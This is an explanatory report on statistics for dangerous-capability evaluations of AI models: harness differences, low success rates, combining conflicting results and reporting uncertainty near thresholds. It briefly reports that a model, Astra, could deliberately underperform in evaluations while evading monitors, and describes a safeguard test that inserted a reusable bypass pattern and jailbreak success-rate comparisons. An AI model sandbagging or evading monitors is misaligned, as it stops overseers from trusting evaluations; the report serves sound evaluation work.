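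The third exercise included low capability scores. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, with ten attempts per task, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier set of hacking challenges. The institutes agreed on a common baseline, and then each varied different settings.

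The models often got different results when they repeated the same task. On Intercode, Model F passed some of its ten attempts and failed others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so on 39.

On Cybench, Model E averaged 10.5% with the baseline prompt, 9.0% when asked to write out its reasoning and 10.0% with a worked example. Model F scored about 8%. A HiBayES analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a tool, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Higher sampling temperature, which makes output more random, reduced the success rate of one model. (Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's summary calls it Model F.)

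The exercise had too few runs to rule out that prompts and tools matter at low success rates. If we treat the runs as independent, detecting a fall from 10.5% to 9.0% would take about 4,800 runs per prompt, and the exercise had 400. With 400, the institutes could reliably detect only a fall to below about 6%. UK AISI lists limited statistical power among the exercise's limitations, along with the small number of models and variations.

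Removing a tool was also a mild change. Python and the command line remained on the test machine, and the models found ways around the missing tool, such as running shell commands from inside a Python program. These workarounds used far more tokens, so a lower token limit might have turned some of the successes into failures.

The exercise's other strand tested two models in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It also compared two judge models with human reviewers, and the judges disagreed with the reviewers about whether a run was safe in roughly 23% and 28% of cases. Institutes that used different scorers could therefore get very different low scores from identical logs.

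The institutes used common code and changed one setting at a time. This is a good way to isolate the effect of that setting, but it doesn't show how much scores vary between independently built harnesses. To measure this broader kind of reproducibility, each institute would have to build its own harness for the same tasks and models.

### Too few harnesses and too few passes

The spread between harnesses is hard to estimate from a handful of them. Even if harness effects follow a normal distribution and we could measure each one perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two harnesses, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of harness that evaluators included.

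Separating the interaction between model and harness from random variation requires running several models repeatedly in each of several harnesses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes that one run per combination can't distinguish the highest-order interaction from noise, and uses three runs per combination.

Low success rates make all of this more expensive. B's three passes give a standard error of about 0.6 on the log-odds scale, nearly as large as the assumed spread between harnesses. Reducing it to 0.2 takes about 25 passes, or 2,500 runs at a success rate of 1%. Testing one model this precisely in ten harnesses would take 25,000 runs and cost $250,000 at $10 per run.

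When a harness has no passes, its observed log-odds are minus infinity, so a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior and on the other harnesses. In their worked examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the standard deviation between related groups that makes values above about 0.2 unlikely and practically rules out 0.7. Their examples contain thousands of answers, enough to outweigh this prior. A's and B's harnesses have only three passes in total, so an evaluator who used the same prior for them would mostly be assuming that the harnesses barely differ.

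## How should results from different harnesses be combined?

If the regulator pooled the runs from A and B, it would report three passes in 70, or 4.3%. That figure averages two different success rates, weighted by the number of runs on each harness. If there had been 500 runs on B with the same share of passes, the pooled figure would be 5.8%, even though the model and the harnesses were the same. Whether to use an average, the best result or neither depends on what the regulator wants to claim.

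### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators distinguishes three kinds of claim and the harness each one needs. The first two columns below list these claims and harnesses, and the third column follows from them.

| Claim | Harness | How to combine several results |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | The strongest credible one, with a budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Keep the best verified result and confirm it with fresh runs |
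| One model is better than another | A shared harness, or a set of harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scorer and budget | Compare the models within each harness, then average the differences |
| The safeguards resist an attack | The one that the assumed attacker would build with a stated budget | Keep the strongest attack within that budget |

If an evaluator optimises a separate harness for each model, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a comparison of systems, not of models. OpenAI also describes a safeguard test of GPT-5.5 in which the UK's AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness. The harness inserted a reusable pattern for getting round the safeguards into each stage of the conversation. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about simple attacks. The playbook also warns that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate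 the danger.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* of July 2026 is compatible with this, because it standardises scoring in every case, and prompts and settings only as far as the purpose requires. Its scope excludes evaluations with tools and many steps, although it says many of its practices apply to them. A and B may therefore have good reasons to use different prompts and command limits, but not different standards for a pass. Answer extraction is a borderline case. If A's code rejects a string in quotation marks and B's accepts it, the sensible remedy is to apply B's code to both sets of logs.

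### One harness for every model, or the best for each

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should use a single harness whenever they compare models. In their example, a model writes a command with a misplaced comma. A strict parser rejects the command and a tolerant one repairs it, so the same output can fail in one harness and succeed in another. They compare a shared harness to a wind tunnel, which holds air density, temperature and flow speed constant so that only the wing differs between tests. To keep the standard up to date, they would publish it in numbered versions and compare scores only within a version.

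The main objection is that no fixed harness is neutral. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness that makes a model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own product. In another result the paper also cites, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% in one harness and 12% in another on a set of 50 programming tasks.

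Zhu and colleagues reply that a harness built for one company's model measures that company's engineering as well as the model being tested. Running a competitor's model in Claude Code or Codex shows how well it works with software designed for another model. The same objection applies to OpenAI's suggestion that evaluators could use the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for coding tasks. But both sides accept a fixed harness for comparing models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues endorse it as one of two valid designs. The other is to run every model in every harness.

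The papers disagree more about how far a ranking from one harness carries over to others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues contend that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks when the models are similarly strong. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) considers rankings more likely to carry over, because it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. The likely exceptions are harnesses and models developed together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analysed nine benchmarks and found no clear evidence that either models or harnesses accounted for more of the variation.

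That analysis does show why a larger test in one harness may not help. It measures reliability with the generalizability coefficient from the last section, which was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. With unlimited tasks and H harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking can rise no higher than

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(interaction)/H]

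where σ² is a variance and the interaction is the one between model and harness. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to only 0.153. If the ceiling with one harness is 0.15, it takes 17 harnesses to reach 0.75. The estimates are rough, because most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. Absolute scores, which a capability threshold depends on, were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

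A fixed harness is riskier when the question is whether a capability exists at all. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a puzzle game after a change of harness. Zhu and colleagues compare controlled evaluation to a written exam and say that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice, but this can be badly wrong for a weak capability. Weaker models may also lose more from an unsuitable harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% on programming tasks across six harnesses, while the stronger Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6% across three. The second range is narrower partly because it covers fewer harnesses. An evaluator who needs both a comparison and a capability claim should use a shared harness for the comparison and a tailored one for the capability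 claim, and report the two scores separately.

### What one success settles

One success in any harness is enough to show that a model can do a task, so B's three passes, if they are real, establish that the model can recover the string. A's 20 failures don't weaken this, and neither would 2,000, because a claim that the model can't do the task would have to hold for every harness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as this kind of existence proof, without any attempt to measure a rate.

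B should still check that the success is repeatable, in case it depended on something like a fault in one copy of the server, but not every run needs to pass. At a success rate of 6%, another 50 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one pass. At 1.3%, the lower end of B's interval, the chance is only 48%, so a second set of runs without a pass would not refute the first.

The success also applies only to the conditions in which it occurred, including B's command limit and running summary. If B used a version of the model without safeguards, the result applies to an attacker who can remove or avoid those safeguards. The result doesn't provide a success rate for any other harness.

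The same reasoning applies to each task in a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. It must therefore have solved six tasks only in the first harness and six only in the second, and failed one in both. Across all the harnesses tested, every task was solved at least once, so choosing the best harness for each task gives a score of 100%.

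This doesn't show that the harnesses suit different tasks. If every run had an 82.1% chance of passing in either harness, single runs from the two harnesses would disagree on 11 or 12 of the 39 tasks by chance. A user also couldn't expect the 100% success rate, because they would need to know the results to choose the right harness for each task. An attacker who can try every harness and recognise a success could come close to it, but would need extra attempts.

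### The best of ten harnesses

Suppose that B tried ten harnesses, made 50 runs in each and reported only the best score. If the model's true success rate was 2% in all ten, each harness had a 7.8% chance of three or more passes. The chance that at least one of them reached three is

1 − (1 − 0.078)¹⁰ ≈ 56%

More than half the time, B would therefore report a score of 6% or higher. On average, the best of the ten would score 5.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

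Trying more harnesses also raises the critical level. If the 2% consisted entirely of false passes, a model without the capability would reach three passes in at least one of the ten harnesses 56% of the time. To keep the chance of a false detection below 5%, B needs five passes in the same harness when ten are tried, compared with four when only one is used.

Choosing the harness with the highest score also often means choosing the wrong one. If the true rate is 6% in one harness and 2% in the other nine, the 6% harness has the highest score, with no ties, only 45% of the time.

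B can remedy a lucky score by choosing the harness first, then making fresh runs in it and reporting only those. These runs give an unbiased estimate for that harness, however B chose it. In the example where every harness has a 2% rate, the chance of reporting 6% or more from 50 fresh runs falls back to 7.8%.

Fresh runs don't correct for a harness that is tailored to one task. If B rewrote the prompt after watching the model fail on this server, the new prompt may contain hints that work only there. The fresh runs would give the right success rate for this server, but probably too high a rate for similar ones. To make claims about similar servers, B has to test the finished harness on held-out tasks, which nobody used while developing it. A regulator concerned only with this server doesn't need held-out tasks, provided a real attacker could also practise on the server.

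The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that reusing development tasks for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five tasks, using 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. It also wants evaluators to record the settings they discarded, which would show readers how many harnesses B tried.

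These proportions suit a strong capability better than a weak one. With 100 tasks and one run per task, the final set would have 20 to 30 runs. The detection limit would be 13.9% with 20 runs and 9.5% with 30. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Near the detection limit, it makes sense to tune on fewer tasks and keep more for the final score.

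### When two success rates are comparable

The definition of a score can also build in selection. Chouldechova and colleagues examine attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, Generation Exploitation had a rate of 89% and GCG, an older method, had 31%. For GCG, the researchers generated one answer per request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 answers per request, eight in each of 49 sampling settings, and judged the most promising one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

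To see how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high sampling temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported an 88% success rate for the best one on the same model, though with a different judge.

They set out two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. If more patients survive two years on one drug than survive three years on another, that doesn't show the first drug is better. A significance test doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the wrong comparison more precise.

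The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the scores measure those quantities. The tasks have to represent the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some requests in a set of 160 supposedly harmful ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, didn't break the providers' rules on any reasonable reading. A judge can also make different errors on two systems while being equally accurate on both. In their example, a judge that is 80% accurate on two systems with the same true rate of 50% gives them average rates of 60% and 46%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that such differences can change the ranking of attacks.

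Harnesses A and B both report the share of single runs that pass, but one allows 30 commands per run and the other allows 100, so their scores measure different things, as two-year and three-year survival rates do. The scores can be compared as results for two complete set-ups, but they are little help in judging which harness is better designed until both allow the same number of commands.

### Putting results on a common scale

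When two evaluators have tested different models in different harnesses, or used different tasks, their evaluations need something in common before the results can be compared. Examiners who set a new version of a school test each year solve the same problem by linking the versions through shared questions or shared candidates. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that linking through candidates is easier in AI, because the same models can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people.

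To convert scores between two harnesses, A and B, evaluators can run a reference model on the same tasks in both. Suppose it passes 40% of runs in A and 60% in B, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds. If another model passes 2% of runs in B, subtracting 0.81 from its log-odds predicts a pass rate of 0.9% in A.

This prediction assumes that changing the harness affects both models equally. With the last section's example interaction of 0.36 log-odds, the 95% range for the prediction would be 0.2% to 3.6%, even if every rate were known exactly. Using many reference models would narrow the range only to about 0.3% to 2.4%, because the tested model may itself suit one harness better than the other.

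Item response theory, the standard method for this in educational testing, places models and tasks on one scale. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with two parameters for each task:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = aθ + b

Here p is the probability that the model passes the task and θ is the model's ability. The easiness b raises or lowers the odds for every model, and the discrimination a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Once evaluators have estimated a and b from models that attempted many tasks, they can estimate θ for a new model from its results on only some of those tasks.

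*Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits ability into a part for the model and a part for the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with estimates from a single fixed harness. But the average model had results in only about three harnesses, including the fixed one, so the two sets of estimates shared much of their data. According to the paper, the small number of harnesses may explain the high correlation.

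Linking works poorly for weak capabilities because failures that everyone expects carry little information. The information that one run gives about ability is

a²p(1 − p)

For a given a, each run gives the most information when the success rate p is 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 2%, p(1 − p) is 0.0196, so each run gives about 13 times less information. If a is 1, placing a model on the scale with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 runs at a success rate of 50% and about 1,280 at 2%. On a four-option test where a model knows 2% of the answers and guesses the rest, each question gives about 18 times less information than it would without guessing.

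Tasks that no model passes can't link results from different harnesses, since they could be slightly or vastly too hard. A Bayesian analysis will still estimate every model's ability, even when two sets of results share no tasks, models or harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out that the connection then comes from the prior, not the data. Evaluators can link harnesses more precisely with easier tasks, but the result for the hard task is then an extrapolation, with the weaknesses discussed in the section on rates too low to observe.

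### Resolving two conflicting reports

A regulator with two reports like A's and B's can go through the following steps, which put the cheap checks before the expensive ones.

1. State the claim. If the regulator wants to know whether an attacker with a certain budget could do the server task, the strongest credible harness matters most. If the question is which of two models is more capable, the regulator needs results from a shared harness.

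2. Check what each report counted. The model version, safeguards, task version, budget and number of attempts per recorded success should match, or the regulator should know how they differ. Each evaluator should also say how many harnesses it tried.

3. Have someone read the logs of the passes. B has only three, and if all of them are false, the conflict disappears.

4. Look for false failures in the lower score by running a positive control through A's harness and counting errors from the model provider. Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors.

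5. Apply A's limits to B's logs. If all three of B's passes came after the 30th command, A's command limit could explain its zero. If they came earlier, the prompts, the memory or chance are more likely explanations. This check needs no new runs.

6. Work out whether chance could explain the remaining gap. For A and B it easily could, as the p-value of 0.55 showed. A repeat in the same harness is also informative. When Zhang and colleagues, who developed the revised ComtradeBench, repeated 15 customer service tasks in one harness, two results changed from failure to success. That moved the score by 0.133, a change of the same order as the differences between harnesses.

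7. If the decision depends on the difference, have the evaluators exchange harnesses and make fresh runs, with the number fixed in advance. They can then change one component at a time, starting with the command limit.

8. Combine the results as the claim requires. If B's passes are real, the model can do the task in B's harness with 100 commands, and the fresh runs give the best estimate of how often. A's zero describes what happens with 30 commands and A's handling of memory, and averaging it with B's score would only hide this. If B's passes turn out to be false, it is tempting to pool the results as no passes in 70 runs, with an upper bound of 4.2%. But that bound applies to the average of the two success rates, weighted by runs. The separate bounds are still 13.9% for A's harness and 5.8% for B's.

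## How is uncertainty near a capability threshold reported?

Once the regulator has settled what the runs show, somebody has to compare the result with a threshold and report the finding. The interval for the success rate may lie entirely below the threshold, lie entirely above it, or contain it. For the server task, the regulator's threshold is 5% and B's interval runs from 1.3% to 16.5%, so B can't say whether the model has reached the threshold. Many weak results are inconclusive in this way, and developers have several stock phrases for them.

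### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

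"Cannot rule out" literally means only that the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold. This is true of any untested model, because with zero runs the upper bound is 100%. The phrase is informative only if readers know how hard the evaluator tried to rule out the capability and what they found. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on strong results in preliminary evaluations and on expert assessments, but it published no scores that day.

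OpenAI then expressed more confidence. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

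The expert-led results are existence proofs, so OpenAI didn't need a success rate and gave none. They cover one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" hardened systems, so deciding that Astra met the threshold took judgement. OpenAI's plain-language version of the threshold also replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. Two days later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* described Astra simply as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

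On 7 August, before it had the finding, OpenAI was already tightening isolation, encryption and monitoring, and pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls. For a decision maker, the safeguards that accompany the phrase "cannot rule out" matter more than the phrase itself.

### Treating a model as if it had crossed

A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold still has to choose safeguards. Anthropic says in the 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help with weapons that calls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, so it deployed the model with them. OpenAI similarly refers to a model from February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

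Anthropic now uses this form regularly. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and later did the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A developer that treats a model as having a capability commits to safeguards without stating how probable the capability is. Readers easily mistake this for a finding that the model has the capability. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, but gentic.news reported that Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 met the threshold. A plot of when models "reached" a level may therefore partly show when developers became cautious.

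### Thresholds judged not crossed

Finding that a model has not crossed a threshold takes more evidence than finding that it has, because the evidence has to cover everything the model might do. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Readers can infer that the margin had shrunk, but without a probability or an interval they can't tell by how much. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds, including CB-2, which it judged the model had not crossed.

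The meaning of "not crossed" also depends on which definition of the threshold applies. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a policy-tracking service, describes how Anthropic reworded CB-2. The earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later text requires the model to be able to replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the same test results could meet the first definition and not the second. A report therefore has to state which version of the threshold it used.

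For CB-2, much of the evidence comes from people working with the model. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the finding for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, highlights Anthropic's dependence on these labour-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers know, the most recent automated CB-2 test is from the Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026. Trials with people are closer to the real threat, but they are usually small, which gives them high detection limits.

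Some findings about a model rest on comparison with a more capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't cross its threshold for automated AI research, because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This approach saves a great deal of testing, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. It also requires tests that can still separate the two models. If both score close to 100%, the test can't show which is more capable. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, points out that Mythos Preview already saturated many of the concrete evaluations.

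Deliberate underperformance is a growing problem for findings of this kind. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade. Such underperformance matters little for a threshold that Astra has demonstrably crossed, but it matters more for thresholds where the evidence is a model's failure.

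### Lower bounds beyond the range of a test

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" refers to the range of METR's tests, not to the lower bound of the interval. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

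Results below the quantification limit have the same weakness at the bottom of the scale. If a model solved three of the five longest tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 15% to 95%.

METR's result supports saying that the best estimate for Mythos Preview lies at or beyond the end of the scale. It doesn't support saying that the model is twice as capable as one measured at eight hours, or that its horizon exceeds 12 hours with 97.5% confidence. The result also applies only to the kinds of tasks in the suite, which are mostly software and research. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

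A score that is still rising with the budget is the other kind of lower bound discussed earlier. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as a ceiling.

### A trial with few successes in either group

For biological threats, evaluators often want to know how much a model helps a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

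The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6%). The internet group serves as the blank, and both groups' completion rates were close to zero.

The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues observed no benefit from the models but did not show that there was none, since the models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is from 10 fewer completions per 100 people to 7 more.

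The researchers had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the results. It estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the Bayesian estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the effect is positive. People often quote the 1.42 next to the 5.2% and 6.6%, although those percentages are for the core sequence.

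The observed ratio is below 1 but the modelled ratio is 1.42, because the model also uses results from the five separate tasks, and the group with language models did better on four of them. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The modelled ratio therefore supports the weaker claim that a modest benefit is more likely than none and a ratio above 2.6 is unlikely, provided that the five tasks resemble the ones that matter.

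The researchers summarise the trial by saying that language models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion. Whether that is right depends on what counts as substantial. A regulator who would require safeguards if a model doubled a novice's chances can't use the trial to rule out a doubling, because all three intervals include a ratio of 2.

Partial progress gave a more sensitive comparison. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This suggests that the models helped people get started, although the 21 results are not independent, since everyone who reached a later step had also passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Both the models and the tools around them have improved since the trial.

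### Adding a safety margin

A decision rule sets in advance which results count as clearing a model. The simplest rule clears a model if the upper confidence bound on its success rate is below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 10% and the model succeeds in one of 50 runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 9.1%, so the rule clears the model.

That bound covers chance variation in a single harness. To include the spread between harnesses, we can work on the log-odds scale. One pass in 50 has log-odds of −3.89, with a standard error of √(1/1 + 1/49) = 1.01. The upper bound is

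−3.89 + 1.645 × 1.01 = −2.23

which corresponds to a success rate of 9.7%. The approximation is slightly less favourable than the exact method, but the verdict is the same. Now suppose that harnesses differ with a standard deviation of 0.7, the value assumed earlier. The two sources of variation combine as √(1.01² + 0.7²) = 1.23, and the bound becomes

−3.89 + 1.645 × 1.23 = −1.87

or 13.4%. The same single pass no longer clears the model.

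The 9.1% bound applies to this harness, and the 13.4% bound to another harness that a competent evaluator might have chosen. If the decision concerns attackers who search for the best harness they can find, even 13.4% may be too low. More runs can bring the second bound below 10%. With two passes in 100 runs, it is 9.6%. But if harnesses differed with a standard deviation above about 1.03, no number of runs at an observed 2% pass rate would bring it below 10%, and the evaluator would have to test more harnesses instead.

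Evaluators may prefer a fixed margin, which is easier to announce beforehand. A harness that is 1.645 standard deviations better than average multiplies the odds by 3.2. To keep such a harness below 10%, the average one has to stay below 3.4%, so the evaluator could use 3.4% as the action level, the point at which safeguards start. A model can get below that level with no passes in 87 runs. This applies both margins in full, which is more cautious than combining them, and it clears far fewer safe models:

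| True success rate in the tested harness | Cleared by "at most 1 pass in 50" | Cleared by "no passes in 87" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 42% |
| 2% | 74% | 17% |
| 5% | 28% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.01% |

### False alarms and misses

Which column is better depends on how bad each mistake is. A miss means clearing a model that is over the threshold, and a false alarm means holding back one that is below it. If a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, expected harm is lowest when the developer clears a model only if the probability that it is over the threshold is below 1/(L + 1). That cutoff is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and about 1% when L = 100. A developer who considers misses much worse than false alarms should therefore treat many models as over the threshold even though they probably aren't.

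The limit that Kaur sets on the likelihood ratio, given earlier only for even odds, is the same rule in another form:

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

where O₀ is the odds before the test. Take the single pass in 50 again, and suppose the success rate is either 10%, which is unacceptable, or 2%, which is acceptable. The result is 0.077 times as probable under the first as under the second. Starting from even odds, the probability of the unacceptable rate falls to 7.2%. That is low enough if L = 10, where the limit is 9.1%, but not if L = 100. If the evaluator had started from odds of 1 to 10, the same pass would clear the model even at L = 100. The starting odds therefore matter as much as the costs, and an evaluator who publishes neither leaves readers unable to check the decision.

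False alarms have drawbacks. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the defensive security work that the company most wants to support. People may also start to ignore alarms that are frequent. gentic.news argues for intermediate warning levels because a single threshold biases developers towards "not crossed" whenever measurement is difficult. An action level below the threshold would be one such warning level.

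### How late a test can notice

A miss need not be permanent, because evaluators test the next model too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how long detection might take. Their mathematical model places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with tests at different levels. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound on the true one. If tests detect danger at a constant rate r and the models have moved a distance d past the threshold, the probability that nobody has noticed is

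exp(−r × d)

In the first example, the threshold is 5 and testing is equally sensitive at every capability level. With the less sensitive of two sets of tests, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of failing to notice that the models have crossed the threshold before the models reach 10. When evaluators do notice, the models are on average 1.5 units past the threshold. With tests four times as sensitive, the average is 0.5 units.

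In the second example, there are very few tests above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder ones. The less sensitive set now misses the crossing completely 40% of the time, and the more sensitive set misses it about 10% of the time. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they assume that tests never give false passes and that danger varies along a single dimension. The numbers correspond to detection rates of about 0.5 per unit for the weaker tests and 2 per unit for the better ones. A model 0.2 units past the threshold therefore has a 10% chance of being detected with the weaker tests and a 33% chance with the better ones. Even with the better tests, "not detected" is the most likely result shortly after a capability appears.

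Evaluators need sensitive tests just above the threshold as well as below it. METR, for example, has a shortage of tasks over 16 hours, the range models are heading towards. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones. They also list motivated reasoning as a barrier. Under a tight deadline, a developer may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and spend its remaining effort justifying that decision. Fixing a decision rule beforehand makes such a dismissal harder.

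### What reports are supposed to contain

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what exactly the developer claims, what was tested, and whether the two match. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site for the international network of AI institutes, recommends reporting enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The network (NAAIMES, 2026) intends its guidance to complement documents such as NIST AI 800-2 by giving outside evaluators more detail on elicitation.

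OpenAI's list of what outside evaluators should report is more specific. It includes the claim, the content of the tasks, the tested system with its reasoning setting and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. It also includes how many samples were compromised by refusals and how confirmed cheating changed the score. But it doesn't include the number of runs or a confidence interval, which readers need to interpret a low score.

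Kaur's template covers the missing statistics in 22 fields, which an evaluator fills in for every category of harm before citing a result with no successes. The fields include the exact number of trials and events, the correlation between related trials, an upper bound, the success rate of a positive control, and the threshold τ with the costs and prior odds used to set it. Another field records whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test. Kaur designed the template for red teaming, and it has no field for the budget or the spread between harnesses, so a report on a weak capability needs both lists.

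In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine documents reported the strength of correlation between related trials.

In the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, the rate of harmful output can depend heavily on whether it is calculated per prompt or per response. Four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be between 0.24% and 1.2%. Claims about deployment should use the rate per response, because users receive individual responses.

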